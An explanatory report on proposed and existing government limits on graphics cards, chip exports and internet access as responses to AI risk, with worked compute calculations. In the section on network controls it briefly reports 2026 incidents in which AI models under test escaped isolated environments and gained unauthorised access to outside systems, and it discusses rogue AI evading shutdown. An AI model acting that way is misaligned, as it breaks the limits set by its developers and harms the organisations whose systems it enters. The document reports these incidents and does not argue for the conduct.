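# Government limits on consumer graphics cards and the internet as a response to AI risk

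## What would be restricted, and why chips and networks are the targets

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does many calculations at once. People buy GPUs to play games, and AI companies use tens of thousands of similar chips at a time to build systems such as ChatGPT. Because of that overlap, some people who fear advanced AI want governments to limit who may hold powerful chips. A few researchers have also studied shutting down parts of the internet if an AI system escapes human control. Governments already restrict chip exports, block some AI services and regulate some AI-made content, often for reasons that have little to do with an AI catastrophe. Some proposals would limit how many gaming cards a person may own at home because of AI risk, but no government appears to have adopted such a limit.

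### One kind of chip for games and AI

A game on a 4K screen redraws about eight million pixels, typically 60 times a second. Each pixel's colour comes from a short calculation that rarely depends on the pixel next to it, so a GPU can spread the work over thousands of cores, while an ordinary processor, which has a handful of faster cores, would work through the pixels in small batches. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090*, the product page for a top-end gaming card, lists 21,760 cores.

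A neural network, the type of program behind current AI, needs much the same thing from its hardware. It consists of layers of stored numbers. Running it means multiplying those numbers by the input and adding up the products, billions of times, and most of the multiplications within a layer can happen at the same time. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) dates the start of the deep-learning era to 2010–2012, when researchers began training AI systems on GPUs. Games now use AI too. The RTX 5090 has cores specialised for AI arithmetic, which games use for DLSS, software in which a neural network fills in pixels and whole frames that the card did not draw. A rule that removed the AI capability from gaming cards would therefore make them worse at games.

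The two product lines still differ a good deal. The usual point of comparison is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that newer models have overtaken but that policy documents still use as a yardstick. Nvidia's datasheet gives its memory and speed. For prices, HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils GeForce RTX 50 Blackwell* reported the gaming card's launch price, and MIRI's *Summary* of a draft international agreement on AI puts sixteen H100s at very roughly $500,000 in 2025. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe.)

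| | RTX 5090 (gaming card) | H100 (AI chip) |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB |
| Memory speed | just under 1.8 TB per second | 3.35 TB per second |
| Fastest link to other chips | PCIe slot, 128 GB per second | NVLink, 900 GB per second |
| Price | $1,999 at launch | roughly $31,000 |

The third row matters most for building large AI models. Developers split the work across thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly and sit idle while they wait for data. Nvidia's H100 has a dedicated link about seven times as fast as the ordinary slot, but the RTX 5090 doesn't have that link.

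High-end gaming cards nonetheless cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and deliver three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar, according to *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that predates GPT-5. The study estimated that data-centre chips would train large models about three times as fast as gaming cards in 2025, and about five times as fast by 2035. Together, these estimates imply that gaming cards would still deliver more performance per dollar when training large models, before counting the cost of extra space, power and engineering. Driver software, the shape of the cards and missing warranties discourage buyers, as does Nvidia's driver licence, which forbids data-centre use. IAPS thought a determined buyer could overcome these obstacles.

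### Training, inference and the units that laws use

Training builds a model by using huge amounts of data to adjust the numbers stored in it. Regulators measure the amount of computation used in training in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common threshold is 10^25 FLOP. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed this threshold by 2025, starting with GPT-4.

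An Nvidia H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit format common in training (half the figure Nvidia advertises, which assumes a shortcut called sparsity). At that speed, one H100 would need about 320 years to do 10^25 operations, and ten thousand would need about twelve days. Real training runs are slower because no cluster keeps every chip fully busy.

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100. Regulators can use it to count different chips on one scale. MIRI puts a single H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so a typical gaming computer counts as between a tenth and a third of an H100-equivalent.

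Inference means running a finished model, such as to answer a question. It takes far less computing than training, and the obstacle for a home user is usually memory. For example, the largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, has 70 billion parameters (the stored numbers). Nvidia has marketed a paired version of the H100 with 188 GB of memory for models of that size. At two bytes per parameter, the model needs 140 GB of memory, which takes five RTX 5090s. Users often compress models to about half a byte per parameter, which lowers quality somewhat. This model would then need 35 GB, slightly more than a single card holds.

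Llama 2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its parameters and run it without going through the developer. Training a leading model takes a building full of chips, but a smaller model can run on a desktop computer. Most of the disagreement about home hardware comes from this difference.

### Why governments look to chips

Sastry and colleagues give the standard case for controlling AI through its hardware, which depends on four properties. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it uses thousands of specialised chips in a building that draws a great deal of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to supply them. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and work out how much computing they provide. The fourth property is that very few companies make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates them, and TSMC uses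 machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. MIRI's draft agreement relies on the same bottleneck.

The other ingredients of AI lack these properties. Methods appear in published papers, training data comes largely from the public web, and a finished model is a file that is as easy to copy as any other.

Opponents of AI restrictions accept much of this. From the New World's *Hardware is Centralized, Software is Decentralized*, a hostile commentary on the Sastry paper, agrees that hardware is by far the easiest thing to restrict, both logistically and legally. It says that buying one GPU takes an order on Amazon and buying a large number takes a deal with one of two or three suppliers, whereas controlling algorithms would mean arresting people for publishing papers or code. The commentary calls a neutral cap on computing the best theoretical compromise between the two camps, but says politics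 probably wouldn't leave it neutral. It is much more critical of chip registries, arguing that a state that insists on knowing everything about a field will go on to insist on controlling it.

Sastry and colleagues, in a passage that From the New World quotes, argue that waiting to regulate how people use finished models would not be enough for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a model takes so little computing power that nobody can reliably find the machine, and copies spread through sharing or theft. On this view, governments should intervene before or during training, when the activity is still large and visible.

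The argument for controlling AI chips applies only partly to gaming cards. The same few companies dominate both markets, and a shop can refuse to sell a gaming card as easily as an AI chip. But the point about detectability mostly does not apply, because a single card in a home gives off no signal that distinguishes AI from a video game. Sastry and colleagues use "AI chips" to mean high-end data-centre chips, and they recommend excluding small-scale AI computing and non-AI computing from any controls, partly to protect privacy. They also concede that better algorithms and hardware make any computing threshold less effective over time, and that some narrow but dangerous models need little computing. These concessions can be used to argue for restricting home hardware, but such restrictions would go well beyond what the paper recommends.

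### Why governments look to the network

Most people use AI as a service that runs in a data centre, so cutting their internet connection ends their access. Open-weight models need the network only for the download. After that they run offline, so blocking the download site later has no effect on copies already made.

The internet also weakens controls on chips, because a company that cannot buy a restricted chip may be able to rent one in another country and use it remotely. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* describes an interim US rule of November 2026 meant to prevent this. The rule requires licences for sending advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where data centres could otherwise rent them out to Chinese customers.

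Another concern is a rogue AI, a system that acts outside human control and resists being stopped. It would need a network connection to reach other computers. Several incidents in 2026 made this less hypothetical. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that OpenAI models under test broke out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI later acknowledged access to four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta acknowledged a similar case. Proposals for an internet shutdown address a worse event than these intrusions, in which a system keeps running on machines its developer does not control.

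### The range of controls

Controls on chips range from paperwork requirements to bans. They are listed below roughly from least to most strict, though the order depends on who is affected. For example, an export licence requirement can ruin a foreign buyer's plans without affecting a domestic buyer.

- Reporting. Companies tell a regulator what they own or run. Sastry and colleagues discuss mandatory reports on large training runs and an international registry of AI chips. A Senate bill of March 2026 would have the US Energy Department publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, according to Congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).
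- Identity checks at sale. Know-your-customer rules oblige a seller to establish who the buyer is and what the goods are for. IAPS wants the US export agency to demand such diligence from firms that ship gaming cards abroad.
- Export licences. These are in force for the most advanced chips. When IAPS wrote, high-end gaming cards bound for China also fell under the licensing rules but qualified for a special exception.
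- Location verification, a technical check that a chip is in a country where it is allowed to be. Accounts of a US bill to require it conflict. OODA Loop's *U.S. inks bill to force geo-tracking tech* reported that Senator Tom Cotton's measure reached high-end gaming cards, while CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes a draft that expressly excludes consumer hardware; the two may concern different versions. Nvidia has meanwhile made its partners join a tracking system of its own if they want to keep official partner status, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* reports.
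- Built-in technical limits. A manufacturer could restrict how fast chips talk to one another, or let an authority disable them remotely. Nvidia has already held down the AI performance of some consumer cards, and IAPS points to a commercial incentive: businesses then have more reason to buy the expensive chips.
- Caps on ownership. MIRI's draft would move any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Governments have so far aimed quantity limits at foreign buyers. Under the Biden administration's abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, a buyer in a middle-tier country could import up to 1,700 H100s without a licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*.
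- Bans. MIRI would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. The Senate bill of March 2026 would halt construction of large AI data centres until Congress passes safety, labour and environmental laws.

Controls on the network range from labelling content to shutting off service. Labelling is the mildest. The REAL Act, a bill in the US House, would require federal officials to disclose AI-made content in their publications. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed the bill in February as introduced but not advanced. Removal, the next step up, requires a platform to take down particular material. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Steptoe records as signed into law in May 2025, requires this for intimate images published without consent, including AI-made ones. Blocking makes one site or service unreachable while the rest of the internet works. A shutdown cuts off service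 to a region, a country or a larger area, which stops everything people there do online.

An order to disconnect a particular AI system is a different kind of measure from all four, because it affects the developer's machines, not the public's connections. Two US bills would grant roughly this power. One, from July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the throttling or full shutdown of models that cost $100 million or more to train, with fines of up to $20 million a day (James, 2026, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the other, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September. It would create a federal department that could order dangerous AI systems disconnected from the internet, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

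### Whether anyone limits gaming cards at home

The Sanders-Casar bill is about as severe as any AI proposal before a national legislature. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, with prison terms of up to 20 years. The ban applies to individuals as well as companies. But the sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes no limit on owning graphics cards. Owning a room full of them would be legal unless the owner used them to build a forbidden system.

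The bill has not become law either. It stayed in committee through the autumn, and in early December Sanders said he would revive it when the new Congress convened in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The newest American chip measure to take effect, the November rule, covers exports and foreign rental.

The evidence that no ownership cap exists is strongest for the United States, where bills and rules get heavy press coverage in English. As of December 2026, another country could have a minor or little-reported rule. But a national cap on gaming cards in a large market would be hard to miss, because it would affect a mass consumer product and the companies that sell it.

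## Proposals to cap how many chips a private person may hold

Campaigners and researchers have published several plans to limit privately held chips, but none sets a number of gaming cards. The strictest would cap unmonitored owners at eight or sixteen top-end data-centre chips, or equivalent computing power. Others would limit the size of a training run, or require chip factories and their customers to register. All are drafts by advocates. A home with one or two gaming PCs would fall far below every numerical hardware limit. The limits would be harder to apply to a room with dozens of gaming cards, or to home hardware ten years from now.

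### From tracking GPUs to a limit of eight

The first prominent call came in March 2023, when *Time* published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down" by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. He wanted governments to shut down all large GPU clusters and cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, lowering the cap over the years as training methods became more efficient. Governments and militaries would not be exempt. He also wanted governments to track all GPUs sold. The essay gives no figure for the cap and doesn't discuss home computers. Read literally, the tracking proposal would put each new gaming card on a register but wouldn't limit how many a person could buy.

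Later that year, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, above which states would ban AI systems, and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, above which developers would have to show that they follow safeguards such as security rules and outside audits. Signatories would review the thresholds at least once a year, and Miotti expected them to fall as algorithms improved. Governments would also report the amount and location of "large concentrations" of advanced chips. Miotti didn't specify how large, and the draft treaty's obligations don't limit how many chips a person may own.

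Two of its provisions could still apply to people at home. It defines advanced hardware as any powerful chip that someone could use to build a system above 10^21 FLOP, and one good gaming card could do that in about six months (the arithmetic is below). Its ban on systems above 10^24 FLOP covers possession and use as well as development. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, so under Miotti's wording, a person with a copy on a home disk would possess a forbidden system, whatever computer they owned.

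A specific limit on the number of chips first appeared in September 2025, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. They suggest a threshold of eight of the most advanced GPUs from 2024, so keeping nine of them in a garage without international monitoring would be illegal. This is the most direct statement about private ownership in any of these proposals. Gamers could misread it as referring to the RTX 4090, the most advanced gaming GPU of 2024, but the book's online appendices describe data-centre hardware, with the H100 at around $30,000 as the example. The limit could mean 8 H100-equivalents if it refers to H100s, or about 18 if it refers to the B200, a data-centre chip Nvidia announced in 2024 that does roughly 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations a second.

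In MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a page of the book's online supplement, the two authors refer legislators who ask for something more concrete to a longer text by MIRI's technical governance team. They call that text a starting point, don't predict that anyone would pass it soon, and acknowledge that they may have made some foolish mistakes.

### Sixteen H100s in MIRI's draft agreement

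The longer text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It sets out an agreement in fifteen articles, which the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. A joint technical body would run the system, and either founding government could veto its decisions.

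The hardware rule applies to a "covered chip cluster", which the draft defines as a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power. Chips count together if they sit in the same place, if the links between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second in total, or if their owners network them to work on a job together. Three servers in one building with eight H100s each would qualify. If a few hundred gamers pooled their cards over the internet to train a model, those cards would seem to qualify too, because chips networked for a shared job count together even when the links are slow.

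Each government would have 120 days to find every covered cluster on its territory and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into someone else's data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this too burdensome, since cloud customers already work that way. They suggest that the US government could take the chips by eminent domain and pay compensation.

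Below the limit, owners could keep their chips at home without inspection, but they could not network them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to avoid monitoring or use them for forbidden training. The rule therefore limits unmonitored concentrations of chips, and only indirectly limits how many a person owns. Someone with 15 H100s at home and 15 more in an office across the country would comply as long as the two sets were never used together. A person could also keep 100 H100s in a monitored building.

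The training limits come in steps. For scale, OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020 to train GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT.

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling anybody.
- From 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP, the developer must report the run in advance, give the technical body access to all code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from both the US and China, physically present at the site, must approve the run in writing.
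- Above 10^23 FLOP, the draft bans further training of a finished model. Any training of a model that predates the agreement falls under this rule.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, it bans training altogether, apart from exceptions that the technical body may grant for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

The article requires approval for the middle band, but the drafters' commentary on it describes only a duty to report. Requiring approval would delay a company, but it would bring American and Chinese inspectors into the home of a hobbyist who let a few gaming cards run for a year or two. Under the definitions, governments are to assume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and in breach of the training limits was aiming for superintelligence.

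Scher and colleagues' rule on existing models is more lenient than Miotti's. They count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Because the weights of many are already public, they consider it infeasible to stop people from using these models and try only to prevent large modifications. The owner of that home copy of DeepSeek-V3 could keep and run it.

MIRI states in its May 2026 summary that the thresholds should exclude most household and personal use, and compares the hardware limit to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. The drafters' main argument is cost, since very few individuals own $500,000 worth of AI chips and nobody reaches the limit by collecting old games consoles. They also note that the 25-gigabit test sets a speed above that of internet connections outside data centres.

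The exemption could shrink, though. Scher and colleagues call their figures guesses and say the limit might have to fall, perhaps to 8 H100-equivalents. If delay posed a security risk, the head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately for thirty days. Keeping it lower after that would require both the US and China to agree.

### Plan A leaves today's devices alone

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* approached the problem from the supply side. The group, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, was known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI development runs out of control. The new scenario recommends Plan A, under which the US and Chinese governments jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

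Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of Plan A's text but is not a listed author, describes the plan's hardware rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories that make AI chips, customers who buy them and data centres that house them would all have to register with the government and submit to inspection. Customers would need further permission to resell the chips, and the data centres would have to be highly secure against cyber-attack. Eventually the chips would carry software that lets either government halt their work at any time. Data centres that train models would also publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they run the code they claim to run.

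The plan has no counterpart to the limit of 16. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the two governments would instead tell chip makers to supply only licensed customers, and would trace chips already sold through power use and customer records. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing AI chips, and that a government that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. The plan can therefore tolerate some missing hardware. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Kokotajlo, similarly justify concentrating on industry on the grounds that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI sits in large data centres that owners can declare.

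People would keep the laptops, phones and gaming PCs they own now. Alexander thinks building a rival data centre out of such devices would be very uneconomical, because small chips lose so much time to memory limits and slow connections. The largest training run spread over distant sites had reached about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, and it used dedicated AI chips. Plan A estimates that training one leading model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers. A government could conceivably enlist that many devices, but not in secret.

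That argument depends on how much consumer hardware exists, so Plan A provides for further limits if production seems on track to reach about twice its current level. Governments might then bring in cap-and-trade, have manufacturers redesign consumer chips so that nobody can train AI on them, or do both. Under cap-and-trade, a government fixes the total that the industry may produce and issues permits, which manufacturers buy from one another. Laptop buyers need no licence but pay more, because manufacturers pass on the cost of the permits. If governments did both, manufacturers would need permits only for chips of the old design and could sell any number of redesigned ones. Alexander expects consumer computing power to reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and much sooner if AI sets off an economic boom.

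Of all these plans, then, Plan A is the only one with a provision written for ordinary consumer devices, and the provision works through production and price. A rich enthusiast could still buy a hundred cards. (Plan A's ban on training new open-weight models is a separate measure and wouldn't involve anyone checking home computers.)

### How many gaming cards make sixteen H100s

The limits in H100s and FLOP are easier for someone with a gaming PC to understand when converted into gaming cards and years. Suppose an H100 does 10^15 operations a second, rounded up from 990 trillion, and training keeps it busy 40% of the time. It then completes 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Suppose also that a gaming card completes a sixth of that, about 6.7 × 10^13.

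The draft agreement covers clusters above 16 H100-equivalents, which is 16 × 6 = 96 such cards, so the 97th card would exceed the limit. One card needs 10^22 ÷ (6.7 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^8 seconds, or nearly five years, to do 10^22 operations. Sixteen H100s together do 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second, so they need 18 days for 10^22 operations, about six months for 10^23 and about five years for 10^24.

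The ratio of six is an assumption. Across MIRI's range of 3 to 10, the answers move in proportion:

| An H100 is faster by | Cards equal to 16 H100s | One card reaches 10^21 FLOP in | One card reaches 10^22 FLOP in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 48 | 87 days | 2.4 years |
| 6 times | 96 | 174 days | 4.8 years |
| 10 times | 160 | 289 days | 7.9 years |

By Nvidia's published specifications, top-end consumer cards fall near the middle of this range for training. Training usually involves multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the results at 32-bit precision. Nvidia rates the RTX 4090 at 165 trillion of these operations a second and the RTX 5090 at 210 trillion. The H100 is rated six times as fast as the 4090 and 4.7 times as fast as the 5090. Cheaper consumer cards run at well below a tenth of the H100's speed.

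The draft agreement, however, would count them differently. It adds up each chip's Total Processing Performance, a measure borrowed from US export rules that multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each input. For an H100 that is 990 × 16 = 15,840. Nvidia advertises the RTX 5090 at 3,352 trillion 4-bit operations per second, but half of those depend on a sparsity shortcut that the formula excludes. That leaves 1,676 × 4 = 6,704, so by this measure an H100 is only 2.4 times as fast as the gaming card. Thirty-eight RTX 5090s would therefore cross the limit.

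The formula overstates how well gaming cards perform in training because it uses their fastest mode, and Nvidia runs them at half speed for the higher-precision sums common in training. Scher and colleagues rely on the $500,000 price of sixteen H100s, but 38 RTX 5090s would also cross the limit and cost about $76,000 at launch prices, excluding the computers to put them in. The cards would draw about 22 kilowatts, which is a lot for a house but ordinary for a small business. Very few households own 38 top-end cards, so the claim about most household use still holds. But more owners are near the limit than the price of H100s would suggest. They probably include some film-rendering firms and former cryptocurrency miners, and possibly a gaming café with forty expensive PCs, since chips in one place count together. It would be impractical for the café to move its PCs to a data centre and have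 customers use them remotely.

The training limits restrict home users less. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. A hobbyist who adapts a model of 8 billion parameters with 100 million tokens needs 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^8 = 4.8 × 10^18 operations. The gaming card in the example does this in 20 hours, using about one two-thousandth of the allowance of 10^22 operations. A home user would reach the limit only through a deliberate project, which is what the drafters intended.

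Scher and colleagues calculate shorter times than those above because they assume 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and chips that are busy half the time. By their estimate, sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 and two years to reach 10^24. They conclude that owners of an unmonitored cluster could reach the lowest threshold, but that reaching the ban at 10^24 would be somewhat impractical. At the same speed, a cluster small enough to escape all monitoring would pass the 10^23 limit on further training of existing models in 73 days. Anyone with half a million dollars of hardware and a downloaded model could therefore break that limit, and the authorities would have to learn of it from an informant or a sales record.

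### Where a consumer chip ends and an AI chip begins

A treaty that exempts consumer hardware needs to define it, and some products on sale today are already hard to classify. Nvidia's DGX Spark, launched in 2025 at $3,999, is a small desktop computer for people who work on AI. It has four times the memory of an RTX 5090 gaming card, so it can hold much larger models, but Nvidia advertises it at less than a third of the card's speed. A definition based on purpose would exempt the RTX 5090 but not the Spark, even though the RTX 5090 is the greater concern when judged by speed.

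Scher and colleagues concede that no clear line separates AI chips from other chips, and their hardware limit doesn't depend on one. If an owner could configure the chips to train or run AI and their total is above 16 H100-equivalents, the cluster needs monitoring, however the chips were marketed. The rule treats the Spark and the gaming card like any other chip, and it would take 127 Sparks to cross the limit. The count ignores memory, a drawback they accept because they consider memory less important overall than operations per second. That reasoning is more convincing for training than for running large models.

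The same difficulty arises in the draft's articles on sales, which forbid anyone to sell or transfer "AI chips" unless the technical body authorises and tracks the transaction. Approval is presumed inside member countries. The draft defines AI chips as circuits designed primarily for AI, including GPUs, and says the term may also cover other hardware that people can effectively repurpose. On a broad reading, an international body would have to track the sale of every gaming card. The commentary suggests a narrower reading, since it asks governments only for "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above 1 H100-equivalent, and an RTX 5090 counts as 0.42. The draft leaves the precise definition to an unwritten annex, and much of the agreement's effect on ordinary buyers would depend on that definition.

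They do suggest a practical marker for AI chips, which is high-bandwidth memory, an expensive type stacked close to the processor. Current AI chips have large amounts of it, and monitoring could begin in the few factories that make it. Gaming cards and the Spark use a cheaper kind, so this monitoring would not affect them.

The proposals would affect hobbyists who buy old server chips. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, has high-bandwidth memory and about an eighth of an H100's speed. By 2025 hobbyists could buy one second-hand for well under $1,000. Alexander reassures readers that a device costing less than $40,000, the price he quotes for an H100, almost certainly doesn't contain that type of chip. This is true of new H100s but not of used V100s, which belong to the same family of products. Under Plan A, a company would need permission to sell its old AI chips. The draft agreement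 is stricter about chips already in the system. It counts surplus and decommissioned chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and it bans reselling their parts without authorisation. A hobbyist who already had a few V100s could keep them, but the supply would probably run out.

Scher and colleagues also considered people who might build a secret cluster out of loose chips. They decided against requiring registration for every chip above 1 H100-equivalent because they expect few such chips to remain unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the large clusters. They acknowledge that enforcement gets harder as the limit shrinks. A site with 10,000 AI chips is likely to be easy to find, they are unsure about 1,000, and they expect detection to become quite difficult below 100. They chose a limit of sixteen partly because anything lower looked even less feasible.

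### A fixed limit and better home computers

Any fixed limit in a treaty will cover different hardware after ten years of progress. The RTX 5090 of 2025 scores 27% higher under the draft's formula than the RTX 4090 of 2022. If later generations improve at the same pace, the top gaming card will pass 1 H100-equivalent in about 2033, at which point governments are supposed to monitor its sale. That extrapolates from only two cards, so the date could easily be wrong by several years. An estimate based on prices gives a similar period. Alexander estimates that the price of a given amount of chip computing falls by 30% a year, and at that rate the $500,000 cluster of 2025 would cost $10,000 in 2036.

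Better algorithms would weaken a cap faster than better chips would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls each year to a third of the previous year's level. The cap would have to shrink at the same rate to keep covering models of the same ability, so the worked example's limit of 96 gaming cards would fall to a single card in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues don't do this calculation, but they also conclude that any verification system that isn't draconian would last only a few years under such a trend, because widespread consumer computers would eventually become dangerous.

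If the limit stays fixed, it gradually covers ordinary owners, and if governments raise it to spare them, they permit larger unmonitored training runs. The drafters therefore propose slowing the progress itself. Their agreement would restrict research into better training algorithms, and MIRI lists more efficient AI chips and methods for training across scattered machines as other restricted subjects. Governments could also cap yearly production of AI chips. This plan would keep gaming PCs free of controls by restricting the research that might have made them dangerous. Some of the restricted chip research would presumably have produced better graphics cards too.

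Plan A would allow more progress and aim to solve the safety problem within a decade or two, before the deal with China fails. Alexander accepts that the deal would fail once someone could train a dangerous AI on academic-grade hardware, since anyone could then be hiding a few supercomputers. He thinks cheap measures could delay that point, but that preventing it entirely might take authoritarian-seeming interventions or a general slowdown in economic growth. The plan therefore keeps the permits and redesigned chips in reserve. For gamers, one difference between the two plans is that an indefinite halt needs to hold back consumer hardware for as long as it lasts, while a temporary one may never need to.

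The redesign would be hard to get right. To keep features such as DLSS, the chip would have to run AI models but be unable to train them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years to develop controls on AI chips that would hold up against a capable government acting covertly, and those chips, unlike home graphics cards, would sit in buildings that inspectors can visit. One precedent on home hardware is discouraging. In 2021, Nvidia limited how fast some gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit on one model. By mid-2022, miners had software that bypassed the limit on most of the others.

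## Rules on sale, export and tracking that already reach gaming cards

The ownership caps above are only drafts, but export controls are law and have covered the fastest gaming cards since November 2023. Americans can still buy as many RTX 5090s as shops will sell them, but sending one to China may require a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls.

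### How the RTX 4090 came under export control

BIS first restricted AI chips in October 2022. Exporting a chip to China required a licence only if the chip was fast at arithmetic and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 GB per second or more. The RTX 4090, which went on sale that month, was fast enough to meet the first condition but needed no licence because its only link was a 64 GB per second PCIe connection. To stay below the 600 GB threshold and keep selling AI chips in China, Nvidia made the A800 and H800, data-centre chips with slower links than the standard models.

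A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced its link speed criterion with "performance density" (Mondaq, *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, 2023). The new rule took effect on 17 November 2023 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, 2023). It closed the gap that Nvidia had used for the A800 and H800 and, because link speed no longer mattered, also covered the RTX 4090. The bureau said the purpose was to restrict China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

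The main test is Total Processing Performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits per input. MIRI's draft agreement later used the same score. A chip that works in several number formats is scored on the format that gives the highest result, and the rule covers chips that score 4,800 or more. Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090 at 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 660.6 trillion without the sparsity shortcut. The second figure gives a score of 660.6 × 8 = 5,285, about 10% over the threshold.

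Performance density is the same score divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. BIS added it so that buyers couldn't get round the limit by combining many small, efficient chips. A data-centre chip with a density of at least 5.92 needs a licence if its score is 1,600 or more. The RTX 4090's density is about 8.7, but the density test doesn't apply to products that manufacturers neither design nor market for data centres, so only the 4,800 limit applies to gaming cards.

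Nvidia responded with cards just below that limit. The RTX 4090 D, released for China in December 2023, has 14,592 cores instead of 16,384, which lowers its score to 5,285 × 14,592 ÷ 16,384 = 4,707. The RTX 5090 D of January 2025 has all the cores of the standard card, but Nvidia lowered its advertised AI speed from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 2,375 ÷ 2 × 4 = 4,750. Nvidia also cut the memory from 32 GB to 24 GB in a second version, released in August 2025. The RTX 4090 D and the first RTX 5090 D would both have needed a licence if they had been data-centre products, because their density is above 5.92.

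The rule includes an exception for consumer products, though news reports often call it a ban on the full-strength cards. The exporter notifies BIS of a planned shipment to China, and the agency has 25 days to decide whether to require a full licence. IAPS stresses that the exception is at the agency's discretion and concludes that Chinese buyers have partial legal access to high-end cards. Nvidia built weaker models, which suggests that it didn't want a mass-market product to depend on that discretion.

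The rules apply to private sellers too. Someone who mails a used RTX 4090 to a buyer in Shanghai is legally an exporter. Mondaq (2026) notes that most export violations don't require proof of intent, and puts the maximum civil penalty at about $370,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal penalties go up to 20 years in prison, though authorities generally prosecute only the worst cases.

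### Whether gaming cards undermine the chip controls

A Chinese company that cannot buy H100s could try to buy thousands of gaming cards instead. IAPS modelled this to 2035, with a hypothetical buyer who acquires as many high-end cards as possible. In the baseline scenario, the buyer imports cards legally and keeps the volume low enough to avoid provoking stricter rules. In the second, the buyer spends huge sums and the US government does not respond. IAPS considers this implausible and uses it as an upper bound. In the third, better enforcement forces the buyer to get some cards from smugglers.

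By this estimate, a well-funded effort could collect hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards within ten years, and better enforcement could cut the number to about a third. At the time, companies typically trained leading models on tens of thousands of data-centre chips. The stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly and, within five years, to train a model on the scale that IAPS then expected of GPT-5, but not to keep up with the leading developers. IAPS also expected the stockpile to provide at most about a fifth as much computing power as China would get from AI chips made at home.

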